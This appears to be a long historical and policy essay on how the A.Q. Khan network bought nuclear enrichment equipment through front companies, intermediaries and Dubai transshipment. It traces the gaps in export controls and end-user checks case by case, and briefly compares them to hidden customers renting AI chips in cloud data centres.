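# The A.Q. Khan network: nuclear procurement through front companies and transshipment hubs, and what it teaches about hidden customers of cloud computing

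## Centrifuge parts, export licences and end-user checks

Abdul Qadeer Khan (1936–2021) was a Pakistani metallurgist who ran his country's uranium enrichment programme on imported equipment, and whose associates later sold such equipment to other governments. From 1972 he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, an enrichment company set up by Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975, taking copied centrifuge drawings and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers, according to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005). Over the next 25 years, Khan and his associates used trading companies in Dubai, a factory in Malaysia and suppliers in countries that had export controls. Iran and Libya have admitted dealing with the network, while North Korea denies buying enrichment technology from it. In October 2003 the United States and its allies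 stopped the BBC China, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and in February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television.

Most of this trade looked like ordinary commerce. A firm received an enquiry, quoted a price, perhaps filled in a form, and shipped the goods. For each purchase, it is useful to ask what the firm and its government could see at the time, and which check should have caught the real buyer. Companies that rent out computing power for artificial intelligence now have a similar problem, because a customer can use chips in a distant data centre without possessing them.

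### Why one plant needs a million parts

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with slightly different weights. Reactors and bombs depend on uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7 per cent of it. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while a bomb typically needs about 90 per cent. The isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant separates them by weight. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning a gaseous uranium compound in a cylinder at high speed. The spin pushes the heavier molecules slightly outwards, and operators draw off gas that is a little richer in uranium-235. Each machine achieves very little, so a plant links thousands of them and passes the gas from one group to the next. The same type of machine can serve a power programme or a bomb programme, so the hardware alone does not show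 what a plant is for.

Albright and Hinderstein estimated in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005) that the 500 centrifuges Iran received from the network in the mid-1990s could have produced about a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium in a year. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a more capable type, enough for roughly ten weapons a year. Each machine has about 100 different components, so Libya's order came to about a million parts. Buying also continues after a plant is built. At Kahuta, the Pakistani enrichment site, political pressure for speed led to shortcuts, and centrifuges broke down and needed replacing, according to Breivik and Toft's *The A. Q. Khan network* (2007), a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment.

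Hardly any of those components looks nuclear on its own. A centrifuge is a rotating machine that needs a motor, bearings, a casing and electronics to control its speed, and the hall around it needs pipes, valves, pumps and gauges. Oil companies also buy precisely machined metal tubes and fittings, and water-treatment works buy pumps, valves and motor drives. Inverters, which regulate the power supply to a motor, are common in lifts and many other machines, and only a particular subset of them suits centrifuges. A specialist reading an order might recognise that subset, but a shipping clerk would not.

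The workers who made centrifuge parts at the Malaysian factory told police they thought they were supplying the gas industry in Dubai. Breivik and Toft report that American officials doubted this account. A machinist could have believed it, though, since a workshop making one kind of part out of a hundred never sees the machine. According to Albright and Hinderstein, investigators initially identified about half a dozen key workshops from Libyan information, and the network had chosen each for the kind of part it could make. An official would have had to put together orders from several countries to recognise that they were for a centrifuge plant.

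### The controls, in the order governments built them

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force on 5 March 1970. In Article III.2, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), each member state undertakes not to provide certain goods to a state without nuclear weapons unless the nuclear material involved is under safeguards, the accounting and inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The goods are nuclear material and equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing plutonium and enriched uranium. The treaty does not define that phrase, and it binds only its members. Pakistan has never signed it, and France did not join until 1992.

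Fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to work out what the phrase covered. According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, they agreed on two memoranda in 1972, and the IAEA circulated them on 3 September 1974. People call the result the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards in the receiving country. The committee attached three conditions: no use in nuclear explosives, IAEA safeguards, and no re-export to a state without nuclear weapons unless that state also accepts safeguards on the item. Members chose not to make any of this legally binding, but each promised to apply the list through its own export law.

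By then India had tested a nuclear device, on 18 May 1974, with the help of technology from Canada and the United States. In 1975 the United States invited six other suppliers to talks in London, which grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a group of exporting states that agree on common lists and guidelines. The IAEA published the group's first guidelines in 1978 on behalf of fifteen governments. The guidelines adopted the trigger list and added conditions, including formal assurances from the receiving government, physical protection of the goods and special restraint in exporting enrichment technology.

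The full group then did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, reconstructs the reasons from British archives. France would not require safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear activities as a condition of supply, and the Carter administration turned its attention to a different technology, the reprocessing of spent reactor fuel. Goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses, which officials then called "grey area" items and which are now called dual-use items, remained off the common list. A British official explained in January 1979 that treating every such export as sensitive would penalise British industry, while accepting any reasonable stated use risked the goods ending up elsewhere.

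Britain had known as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be looking for inverters. With no working group to take the matter to, it imposed its own controls on them in 1978 and asked other manufacturing countries, one by one, to do the same. Stewart thinks that if the group had kept meeting, it would probably have become the main forum for controlling such goods. That is a guess about a group that could not settle its central question, but it is well documented that approaching countries one by one was slow, and Pakistan was buying throughout.

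After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's secret weapons programme had bought dual-use items that were not on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list and used them to build items that were. This discovery revived the group. Hansard (1992) records that 27 countries agreed in Warsaw in 1992 on guidelines and a list for dual-use goods. Typical entries include machine tools and lasers. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, members choose entries by asking whether proliferators have sought an item, whether governments can control it, and whether controlling it would be useful. Entries are narrow, with technical thresholds, so that ordinary trade can continue. The Warsaw meeting also set up a system for sharing refusals. A member that refuses a dual-use export notifies the others, and they consult it before approving the same sale.

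Some of the network's orders fell outside the narrow export control lists. Breivik and Toft describe goods slightly below the listed specifications and basic components that no list covered. A catch-all control addresses this gap by requiring a licence even for unlisted goods when the exporter knows or is told that they may be used in a weapons programme. Many countries, including the United States, already had such a rule, but the NSG added one to its dual-use guidelines only in May 2004, after the network was exposed and a month after the UN Security Council had ordered all states to adopt export controls. Because a catch-all depends on information about the buyer rather than the goods' specifications, it has no effect when the exporter has no suspicion and the government has no intelligence.

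### What membership of the group means

The NSG is a political agreement with no treaty, secretariat, general budget or inspectors. It makes decisions by consensus, but each state's licensing office decides on individual sales under national law. The group's own account, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), presents national licensing as a matter of sovereignty and stresses that cooperation is the rule and restriction the exception. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites to verify nuclear material and activities, but they do not track shipments of parts such as valves.

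Forty-eight governments now take part. The dates below come from the group's own list, which gives 1974 for the founders, although they first met in 1975.

| State | In the NSG since | Place in the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Germany | 1974 | Urenco partners and home to firms that Pakistan approached |
| United States | 1974 | Followed the network and pressed other governments to act |
| Japan | 1974 | Home of a maker of precision machinery that reached Malaysia |
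| Netherlands, Switzerland | 1978 | Home to early suppliers |
| Italy, Spain | 1978, 1988 | Source or route of workshop machinery for Libya |
| South Africa, South Korea | 1995 | Home to firms that investigators linked to Libya's order |
| Turkey | 2000 | Site of workshops that assembled motors and power supplies |
| Pakistan, Iran, Libya | Not in the group | Buyers |
| United Arab Emirates, Malaysia, Singapore | Not in the group | Trading, manufacturing or transit points |

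The bottom row is the obvious weakness. Malaysia had the industry to make centrifuge parts but little experience of nuclear trade, and its police later maintained that the country had no duty to enquire into exports of such items. In South Africa and Turkey, NSG membership itself created a problem. Albright and Hinderstein argue that companies there could receive goods from other NSG states essentially without end-use checks because their governments had joined. Turkey joined in 2000, the year Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges. A licensing officer in Germany or Italy then had less reason to question an export to Turkey, and nobody in the group was responsible for checking whether Turkey's controls worked.

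### One export from enquiry to delivery

In a hypothetical example set some years after 1992, a trading company in Dubai asks a manufacturer in an NSG country for sixty inverters for a water-treatment works in a neighbouring state. The checks follow the usual sequence.

The sales department sees an order first, and often most clearly, because it has the specification, the quantity, the proposed price and the delivery address. It can telephone the waterworks, search the company register and ask its own engineers whether a waterworks would want this model. Unless it does, it has to take the declared purpose on trust, but these checks may lose it the order. Albright and Hinderstein found that many companies had little reason, from conscience or fear of punishment, to test the cover stories they heard.

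Next, the exporter itself classifies the product by comparing its data sheet with the national control list. In Britain this is the *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), whose dual-use categories include nuclear equipment, materials processing and electronics. If the exporter concludes that the inverters are not on the list, and has no reason to consider the catch-all, it normally ships them without a licence and no licensing official sees the order, so the state has less information at this step than at any other.

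If these inverters are on the list, the exporter applies for a licence, and an official at the licensing office receives the application, the technical data and the names of the trading company and the waterworks. The official can ask technical specialists, diplomats and the intelligence services, and can check whether another NSG member has refused the same buyer. Other members' approvals are harder to find out about. In 2005, at least, members told each other about refusals but not approvals, so an official could not see that the same trading company had just bought pumps in one country and gauges in another.

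The file will also contain an end-user certificate, a signed statement saying who will use the goods and for what. For trigger-list goods, the receiving government gives the assurances. The practice is looser for dual-use goods. Under the guidelines in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), the supplier should obtain a statement of use and location from the end user, along with an assurance against nuclear explosive use. The signer is the person under scrutiny, or someone posing as that person. An embassy can confirm that the waterworks exists and ask its manager whether the signature is genuine. Without those checks, the certificate shows only that somebody signed it. A false statement can help a prosecutor, but only after the goods have gone.

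The office then approves the export, approves it with conditions, or refuses it. According to the NSG, refusals are rare, and almost all have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. The official has no such reason to refuse an export to a waterworks in a country that raises no concern. If the office refuses, it notifies the other members, but this helps only if the buyer tries again under the same name.

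Customs officers at the port see the licence, the invoice and the export declaration, and they can open a crate and count sixty inverters, but they cannot tell who will receive the shipment next. Once it lands in a foreign free zone, where goods can enter and leave without ordinary import formalities, the exporting state's officers have no authority over it, and local officers may have no reason to inspect it. Albright and Hinderstein reported that most of the items found in Libya had passed through Dubai, some more than once.

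Finally, officials of the exporting state may visit the waterworks, if the host government consents, to see whether the inverters are there and running. A visit is good evidence about the units installed that day, but much weaker evidence about spares or about what happens the following year. It is also the only step at which anyone from the exporting side sees the end user directly instead of relying on documents.

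### Fronts, shells, intermediaries and hubs

The trading company in the example could be several different things, and a checker would look for different evidence in each case.

A front company has real or apparent trade of its own but buys goods for a customer it conceals. According to Breivik and Toft, Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, ran a computer company that the network used as a front for shipments and payments. Such a front can pass a simple check because it has an office, a telephone and perhaps real customers. A mismatch between its trade and its order may expose it, for example if a computer dealer orders machined aluminium parts for which it has no obvious need.

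A shell company is a registered company with little or no business, staff or premises of its own. An invented example is a firm registered six weeks ago at an address it shares with hundreds of others, with a hired director who sits on dozens of boards. A visit to the address may be enough to show that the firm has no real operations there. It is harder to find the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018) covers 106 cases of hidden ownership. It was published by FATF, which sets global standards on money laundering, and the Egmont Group, an association of national financial intelligence units. Shell companies were a key feature of the schemes, and front companies appeared less often. The Khan network's records tend to show more fronts than shells, probably because a manufacturer expects its customer to have some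 use for a machine, while a bank may want little more than documents.

An intermediary is anyone between maker and user, such as an agent, broker, distributor, freight forwarder or reseller. Tahir was one when he signed a contract with the Malaysian factory in December 2001 for parts bound for Libya. Most intermediaries are honest, and even those inside a scheme may not understand it. FATF and Egmont Group judged that about half of the professional intermediaries in their cases, chiefly lawyers, accountants and company-formation agents, were complicit. Only four had reported anything suspicious. Those figures come from money-laundering cases that investigators had already uncovered, so they don't represent the trade in general, but they give reason to doubt that middlemen will raise the alarm.

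Transshipment means sending goods through a third country, where they may receive new labels or papers before moving on. A transshipment hub is a port where this happens routinely, nearly always for lawful reasons. Dubai was the network's hub. The Malaysian parts on the BBC China went there for repackaging before they left for Libya. The exporter's papers named Dubai as the destination, which was true only of the first voyage.

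### The purchases that show the checks at work

The better evidence on sellers and licences comes from Pakistan's buying in Europe from 1975, when most of the goods were not on any common list; the sale to Iran through Dubai from 1987; and Libya's order for a complete plant, including the parts from Malaysia. Inspectors, police or prosecutors have left a record of each, though an uneven one, and each strained a different part of the system. Little is on record about North Korea's purchases, Iraq appears to have turned down an offer from Khan in 1990, and no sale to Egypt or Syria has been confirmed. Two purchases from outside the network, of spark gaps (a kind of high-speed electrical switch) for Pakistan and of pressure gauges for Iran, are also relevant because the end user's name was decisive in both. The suspected diversion of AI chips through Singapore and Malaysia raises the same question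 of who the customer was, in a trade where the goods may never need to leave the data centre.

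## Pakistan's purchases in Europe, 1975 to 1990

Khan's employer, the Fysisch Dynamisch Onderzoekslaboratorium (FDO), was an Amsterdam laboratory that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. Ricke (2012), a former customs investigator, writes in *Der Aufstieg Pakistans zur Atommacht und der Beitrag deutscher Unternehmen*, a study of German court cases, that the Dutch economics ministry cleared Khan only for lightly classified papers on the Dutch centrifuge. But Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo without clearance within a week of starting, and kept going back with FDO's consent. In 1974 he translated highly classified documents on German centrifuges and had them to himself for sixteen days. He could often take papers home.

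The drawings Khan took to Pakistan showed which parts a centrifuge needed, and his list of suppliers showed which firms had already made them for Urenco. He also had friends in the trade from his student years, and two of them, the German engineer Heinz Mebus and the Dutch metallurgist Henk Slebos, became buyers for Pakistan.

Frits Veerman, an FDO photographer whom Khan had asked for pictures of centrifuges, later told the BBC that he had warned his superiors in 1975. That October, after Khan reportedly asked suspicious questions at a trade fair in Switzerland, FDO moved him off enrichment work at the authorities' insistence, but nobody arrested him. Ruud Lubbers, then economics minister and later prime minister, said in 2005 that American intelligence had asked the Dutch to leave Khan alone so that it could watch him. Lubbers was recalling events from thirty years earlier that reflected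 badly on his own ministry. Richard Barlow, a CIA analyst who followed Pakistan from the mid-1980s, recalls that the US government constantly raised the matter and the Dutch did nothing. Both accounts appear in *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper, 2007), a report by a Dutch campaigner against the arms trade.

A Dutch government working group investigated the Khan affair in 1979, after German television broke the story. Its original report concluded that Khan had obtained parts of a very advanced centrifuge design, but the version sent to parliament left this out, according to the chronicle Kernenergie in Nederland. The ministries released the original only in 2005.

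In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years for espionage. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 1985 because he had never properly received the summons. Laufer writes that the prosecution did not try again because nobody could serve papers on him in Pakistan or recover the documents. As a result, no surviving judgment establishes what he took. By 1980 the Dutch were preparing a new list of nuclear items and meant to add printed matter and other technical documents, a minister told the British parliament (Hansard, 1980).

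### Frequency inverters from Britain

The search for inverters began before Khan returned to Pakistan. In August 1975 S.A. Butt, a physicist at Pakistan's embassy in Belgium, asked a Dutch company for some. By 1978 the orders had reached Britain, where one maker was the British operation of Emerson Electric, an American company. That July an MP asked about inverters that TEAM, a German company, had bought for supply to Pakistan. Tony Benn, the energy secretary, replied that equipment specially designed for centrifuge plants had not been under export control at the time, but now was. He gave no quantity, price or declared use (Hansard, 1978).

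Before the change, a seller who looked up the goods would have found no obstacle to the sale, and the customer was a firm in West Germany, which was Britain's partner in Urenco. The specification revealed the orders' purpose because, according to Breivik and Toft, it suited only enrichment centrifuges. A British assessment, summarised by the Wilson Center, linked Pakistan's "piecemeal" purchases directly to a centrifuge unit for weapons-grade uranium.

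Foreign Office papers from 1978 show how the British government acted on that knowledge. Officials agreed to amend the export order to match the trigger list, according to the summary in *Pages 171-180 from FCO 372113* (2023). Britain introduced a separate control on inverters in response to the Pakistani order. If only Britain refused, Pakistan could order elsewhere, and the British manufacturer would lose the business for nothing. The Department of Industry therefore grouped other possible suppliers by their technology and manufacturing capability. A note summarised in *Pages 99-105 from FCO 372113* (2023) recommends promptly approaching every government in the top two groups except Australia's. The Foreign Office did not expect to stop the programme. Pakistan had the technology to make inverters itself, and delay might be the best outcome available, according to *Pages 75-80 from FCO 372113*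 (2023).

British officials stopped one sale through an intermediary, but another shipment had already gone. According to the National Security Archive (2011), which published American cables on the affair, Britain approached other governments in November 1978. Swedish officials worried about controlling goods that were not on the trigger list. A West German diplomat said his country had "more than adequate controls over exports", although Pakistan had already made significant purchases there. In December the CIA warned that Pakistan might still obtain the main parts it was missing. By Khan's account, his engineers had first enriched uranium on 4 April that year, before Britain changed its rules.

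The classification check failed. Officials recognised the order's purpose fairly quickly once they looked into it, but they needed months to gain the legal power to refuse the order.

### Steel tubes from the Netherlands

Van Doorne's Transmissie (VDT), a largely state-controlled company in Tilburg that belonged to the vehicle builder DAF, sent Pakistan high-strength steel tubes, which were unfinished versions of the centrifuge's spinning cylinder. According to Slijper, VDT exported 6,200 of them between 2 November 1976 and 10 September 1979, and on that last day customs officers at Schiphol airport held another 300. VDT's management was convinced that the tubes were for centrifuges, so what the buyer declared hardly mattered in this case.

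The economics ministry knew about the deal from the start. Breivik and Toft write that officials asked for the export not to go ahead, but they had no specific ban to invoke and the order was too large for the business to turn down.

The ministry got better information on 25 April 1977, less than six months after the first delivery, when Nico Zondag made a statement to a security officer of Urenco's Dutch branch. A ministry security official and an agent of the BVD, the Dutch security service, were present. Zondag ran a metalworking firm that supplied Urenco, and Slebos had been his commercial director until 1976. He reported that Slebos had brought him a metal tube to treat, told him it was connected with centrifuges, and shown him construction drawings. The BVD considered investigating Slebos further but decided that it was not opportune.

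According to the working group, Slebos found a French firm, Calorstat, to do the job instead. Calorstat was also a Urenco subcontractor, and in February 1979 two Urenco employees happened to see the tubes there. By June the BVD had learned that the customer was Pakistani. Nobody stopped the exports until September, more than two years after Zondag's statement.

According to an American embassy cable published by the National Security Archive, VDT's manager said the firm had done everything openly, had filled only five or six orders, and had sold very common tubes that anyone could order anywhere. He also said that when customs returned the 300 tubes, "we noticed we needed an export license". That requirement seems at odds with his claim that the tubes were very common. VDT still won in court in 1984. The judges found no proof that its tubes had been developed specifically for centrifuges,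 and they treated whether someone might use them in centrifuges as a separate question. The prosecution did not appeal. In a secret memo, a senior foreign ministry official complained that the acquittal seemed to be due mainly to the prosecutor's lack of interest.

The British list had not included inverters. A rule did exist in the VDT case, but it depended on what the maker had designed the tube for, while the evidence concerned how the customer would use it. Khan's old employer FDO, which had also dealt with Pakistan, was acquitted the same year. Its sales manager had travelled to Pakistan three times and says he briefed the BVD before and after each trip.

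### A uranium-gas plant from Freiburg

Pakistan also needed uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. CES Kalthof, a small firm in Freiburg run by the merchant Albrecht Migule, sold Pakistan a factory to make the gas. Ricke, who relies mainly on the 1985 judgment, considers the factory the most important unlicensed German export to Pakistan.

Migule signed three contracts with a Karachi company called Arshad, Amjad and Arbid. The first, signed on 13 November 1976, covered the plant for the fluorine chemicals and cost 5.4 million marks. The other two, signed in January and March 1977, covered the uranium stages and cost 3.8 million and 5.9 million marks. For about 15 million marks in total, Pakistan received a complete production line whose only purpose was to prepare uranium for enrichment. Migule sent it in 62 partial shipments between May 1977 and April 1980, declared as "machines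 and equipment for a chemical factory", which was accurate but incomplete. Customs officers cleared the goods without objection and even provided Migule with a storage hall.

This plant did need a licence. Migule knew that but never applied, so the licensing office had no file on him. The Karachi company was a front. According to an account that Ricke cites, one of the people Migule negotiated with was a director of the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, which had been a rival of Khan's laboratory since 1976. The judgment does not mention Khan. But Ricke thinks Mebus probably introduced the two sides, and Migule hired Mebus in April 1977 to work on the projects.

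The CIA came across representatives of two German firms near a Pakistani uranium mine in the spring of 1979, and Washington told Bonn without naming the firms. It named them on 16 June 1980, and Britain sent the same information a month later. The shipments had ended by then. The economics ministry in Bonn still saw no reason to act. An official noted in September that the licensing office had never heard of Kalthof through licence applications or other correspondence. The ministry took the absence of applications as a reason not to investigate, although a firm exporting without licences would not have applied for them.

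Britain supplied more details, and in October the ministry ordered an audit. The regional finance office treated the case as a matter for an administrative fine and passed it to prosecutors only after the magazine *Stern* reported it in 1981. In March 1985 a Freiburg court ordered Migule to pay 30,000 marks and gave him a suspended sentence of eight months, at a time when the maximum was three years.

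### How the buyers got round the checks

Some of these methods need no false papers. A government that controls an item must describe it, and the buyer can then look for something just outside the description. In 1985 Slebos applied for a licence to export 10,000 small steel balls, which he described as bicycle balls. They were the same size as the balls in Urenco's centrifuges. The Dutch ministry drafted an addition to the control list that would have covered them, but for unknown reasons it never took effect, and officials had to tell Slebos he could export the balls freely.

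Buyers also ordered from companies' foreign subsidiaries. Emerson's inverters came from its British operation, and in 1983 Slebos ordered an American oscilloscope, an instrument for measuring electrical signals, through the maker's Dutch affiliate. Such an order goes to a local sales desk and, if anyone raises the question of a licence, to a local licensing office. The parent company's government may learn of it late or not at all. Washington was following Pakistan closely by the end of the decade, but the CIA and the State Department only belatedly discovered, in 1978, how fast the programme was moving, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb*.

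Pakistan made some of its purchases through its embassies, which customs officers could not search. According to Ricke, Butt ran purchases from the Paris embassy from 1975 to 1985, and Pakistani embassies were involved in several cases prosecuted in Germany. The German broadcaster WDR reported that the embassy in Bonn paid 750,000 guilders into Slebos's account in 1985 and 1986. Resident agents such as Slebos and Mebus were useful because suppliers could treat sales to them as domestic. A Dutch factory that sold to Slebos had a Dutch customer with a Dutch address, and exporting the goods seemed to be his responsibility.

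Sometimes the agent added a shell company as well. In 1981 the electronics company Philips sold equipment worth 800,000 guilders to OPAK Intertrade, a Swiss letterbox company that a tax adviser had set up for Slebos. OPAK resold it to a cover firm in Islamabad, and Philips paid Slebos a commission of 76,000 guilders. Slijper does not establish what Philips knew, but the company's sales staff could at least have asked why a trader in the Netherlands was earning a commission when a Zurich company bought equipment it had no evident use for. Philips later became more careful. When Slebos wanted oscilloscopes in 1984, it refused to deliver them without approval from the ministry.

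When buyers were refused, they went elsewhere. The tubes went to Calorstat after Zondag turned Slebos away. The Dutch ministry refused a licence connected with a Japanese lathe for Punjab Fertilizer, a firm that officials suspected of buying for the nuclear programme. Slebos's lawyer told the court that the firm had since bought two identical machines directly from Japan.

Governments' one fairly effective response was to warn likely sellers about the buyer. Dutch investigators told company after company not to deal with Slebos, even for goods that needed no licence. His lawyer complained that this amounted to banning Slebos from his profession. According to the Wilson Center, West German officials found in 1985 that aluminium tubes sought by Pakistani agents had not left the country, and that the firms concerned had been told they needed a licence. Such warnings avoid the problem of defining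 which goods to control, but they reach only the firms that officials think to contact, usually in only one country.

### Who knew

Some sellers were clearly deceived, or had little reason for suspicion because they saw only one ordinary part. The role of several other firms in court records from the 1980s is less clear. Ricke describes a German trading company that received an order for tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that can strengthen a nuclear explosion. Its owner heard that the gas was for Pakistan and called the licensing office, which told him he needed a licence and a statement of use from the recipient. The customer then named a company in Hong Kong and supplied a forged statement about luminous paint. The office granted the licence, and the gas went to Pakistan. The owner had done more than most sellers by calling, but neither he nor the office seems to have asked why the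 destination changed as soon as selling to Pakistan became difficult.

Rudolf Ortmayer, the man behind that order, managed a firm near Hanau called NTG. He sold equipment for making reactor fuel to Pakistan's atomic energy commission under labels such as "scientific equipment". He had also asked the licensing office about exporting a controlled zirconium alloy. An employee there told him that a permit was uncertain and that nobody could tell the alloy from stainless steel by looking at it. Ortmayer knowingly declared it as stainless steel. In October 1990 a court in Hanau sentenced him to five years in prison.

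VDT falls somewhere between the trading company and Ortmayer. It sold openly and with the ministry's knowledge, and its managers had guessed what the purchase was for. I doubt the company was deceived, but no court found that it broke the law.

Slebos is the clearest repeat case, and the courts dealt with him several times. In 1985 he testified that Khan had come to his home early in 1977 and asked him to supply a laboratory that would enrich fuel for a reactor in Karachi, and that he had supplied the project ever since. The explanation is weak, because the Karachi reactor ran on natural uranium, not enriched fuel, and Slebos, a metallurgist who had worked on Urenco contracts, might have been expected to check. In 1980 the head of the Dutch economic investigation service warned him about three suspicious transactions. Slebos testified that he realised the goods might be for the enrichment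 project, but carried on because he was short of money and thought he was risking a fine.

Customs caught him in October 1983 trying to export the American oscilloscope without a licence. A court sentenced him to a year in prison in July 1985, and in 1986 an appeal court reduced the sentence to six months, suspended, and a fine of 20,000 guilders. The judges noted that he had not been prosecuted before and that nobody had proved the instrument was for the nuclear programme.

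In December 2005 a court in Alkmaar convicted him again, for five unlicensed exports between 1999 and 2002 to an institute in Pakistan widely regarded as a purchasing arm of Khan's laboratory. The goods included pressure gauges, graphite and bearings, according to Slijper's *Key Khan network middleman convicted* (2005). The court sentenced him to a year in prison, eight months of it suspended, and fined him and his companies 197,500 euros. In January 2009 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal raised the prison term to 18 months, six of them suspended, and imposed 135,000 euros in fines, according to Stop Wapenhandel's *Dr. A.Q. Khan Case*.

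Zondag gave the authorities a name, a type of tube and its purpose, but they did nothing. In 1982 the director of a Dutch firm called Highways International became suspicious of an order from Slebos for several hundred kilos of depleted uranium and contacted the Israeli embassy in Brussels. The authorities stopped the cargo and arrested the director, who was the only person to stand trial. A seller who followed these cases would have concluded that reporting a customer was riskier than supplying one.

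### Were the goods legal to sell?

AFP's *Dutch Businessman Defends Nuclear Exports To Pakistan* (2005) reported that Slebos told Dutch television that year he had made the shipments but denied that they were illegal. Most of the suppliers in these cases could have offered a similar defence, though it is sounder for some than for others.

The claim that the goods needed no export licence was sound for the first British inverters, as Benn conceded. It held up in court for the Dutch tubes, though the manager's description of them as common goods is difficult to reconcile with his own managers' belief about their use. It was false for Migule and Ortmayer, who knew that they needed licences. It was partly true for Slebos, because some of his goods were on no list, but he broke the law over the oscilloscope and again in the exports for which courts later convicted him. From 1996 the Dutch government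 also had a catch-all control. It used this control 22 times up to 2004, and Slijper estimates that about two-thirds of those cases involved Slebos.

The legality of a sale is also a weaker defense than the suppliers wanted it to be. Export control lists covered only what officials had thought of by a certain date, and Pakistan's buyers looked for what they had missed. A seller might know the end use of an unlisted item, but until catch-all controls were introduced, the law seldom required the seller to disclose it.

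The other common defence was that someone else would have filled the order. British officials feared this would happen with the inverters, and if Slebos's lawyer was right, it did happen with the Japanese lathes. But the defence overlooks the value of delay. American officials thought that controls could slow the programme and raise its costs even if they could not stop it, and the Foreign Office had settled for much the same aim. There is no good measure of how long the refusals delayed the programme. The Kahuta plant was not fully operational until 1984, but Breivik and Toft attribute that to technical difficulties that Pakistan could not solve through purchases, so the refusals may explain only part of the delay.

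Slebos also defended his exports on political grounds. He told Dutch television that he had prevented wars by giving Pakistan a counterweight to India, and that his work was finished once Pakistan tested a bomb in 1998. All five exports in his 2005 conviction took place after that test.

By the mid-1980s Khan was reportedly ordering twice as many components as Pakistan's programme needed. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) reported that most of the suppliers who seemed to know what the parts were for were Europeans who had dealt with Khan since Pakistan was developing its own nuclear technology. These suppliers were still in business when Khan began selling nuclear technology himself.

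## The sale to Iran through Dubai, 1987 to 1995

In the mid-1980s Khan's laboratory at Kahuta, by then called Khan Research Laboratories, began to move from its first type of centrifuge, the P-1, to the more productive P-2, which left it with surplus P-1 machines and parts. *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan*, a chapter of a 2007 dossier on nuclear black markets from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, traces the export business to this surplus. Khan already had brokers, financiers and front companies abroad that could sell as well as buy. Christopher Clary concluded in his master's thesis, which the Federation of American Scientists summarised in *A Study of the AQ Khan Network*, that the selling network grew out of part of the buying network.

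Hardly anyone in Pakistan could have counted the surplus parts. According to the IISS dossier, only the president had the authority to question what Khan imported or exported, and the laboratory's security staff reported to Khan. It is unclear whether all the excess parts reached Pakistan or whether some went to Dubai for storage or onward shipment. Orders meant for resale came from the same buyers as orders for Kahuta, so a European manufacturer that had accepted Pakistan as a customer had no easy way to learn that it was now supplying someone else.

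### The offer of 1987

Iran had first tried to buy nuclear technology openly. Its officials told the IAEA that foreign nuclear contracts worth about $10 billion went unfulfilled after the 1979 revolution, that later attempts to buy research reactors also failed, and that in the mid-1980s Iran decided to get enrichment technology on the black market (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions*, 2007). Iran also gave the IAEA a letter dated 28 February 1987, in which the head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran told the prime minister that the work should stay fully confidential. The prime minister endorsed it on 5 March.

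The two sides met in Dubai that year. The IISS names three people on the network's side: S. Mohamed Farouq, the Indian-born head of a Dubai computer business; his nephew, the Sri Lankan businessman Tahir; and, reportedly, Heinz Mebus, who had made purchases for Pakistan. It also reports that an Iranian military front company sent a representative, but Iran told the IAEA that only its atomic energy organisation took part in the programme. In 2005 an American official told Arms Control Today (*IAEA Criticizes Iran Cooperation*) that the IAEA was not yet certain who had attended.

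The offer was a single handwritten page with no date, name, signature or address, according to a statement by the IAEA's head of safeguards, *Implementation of Safeguards in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005). It listed a disassembled sample centrifuge with drawings, specifications for a complete plant, materials for 2,000 centrifuges and supporting equipment. It also listed equipment for turning enriched uranium gas into metal and casting it, a step towards a weapon.

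Iran says it took only the drawings and some components of one or two machines. The IISS puts the price at $3 million and adds that the network supplied information on its own suppliers, which Iran used as a buyer's guide. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006) offers some support for this. It reports that delivery papers Iran showed inspectors in February 2006 tended to confirm that Iran had bought other items on the list directly from manufacturers. For exporters, the guide may have been the most damaging part of the package, because an enquiry from an Iranian company would reach the right firm with the right specification and no visible connection to Khan.

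Iran also held a 15-page document on making uranium metal and casting it into hemispheres, a shape related to weapon components. Iran said the network had included the document without being asked. The inspectors found no sign that Iran had used it, but called its presence in Iran a matter of concern.

No outside authority saw the one-page offer until January 2005, almost eighteen years after the meeting, and the IAEA did not get its own copy until October 2007. The agency then concluded that Iran's statements about the 1987 purchase were consistent with what it had learned from interviews with officials and network members and from its own procurement enquiries. It still could not say who had written the page.

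### Two containers and two briefcases

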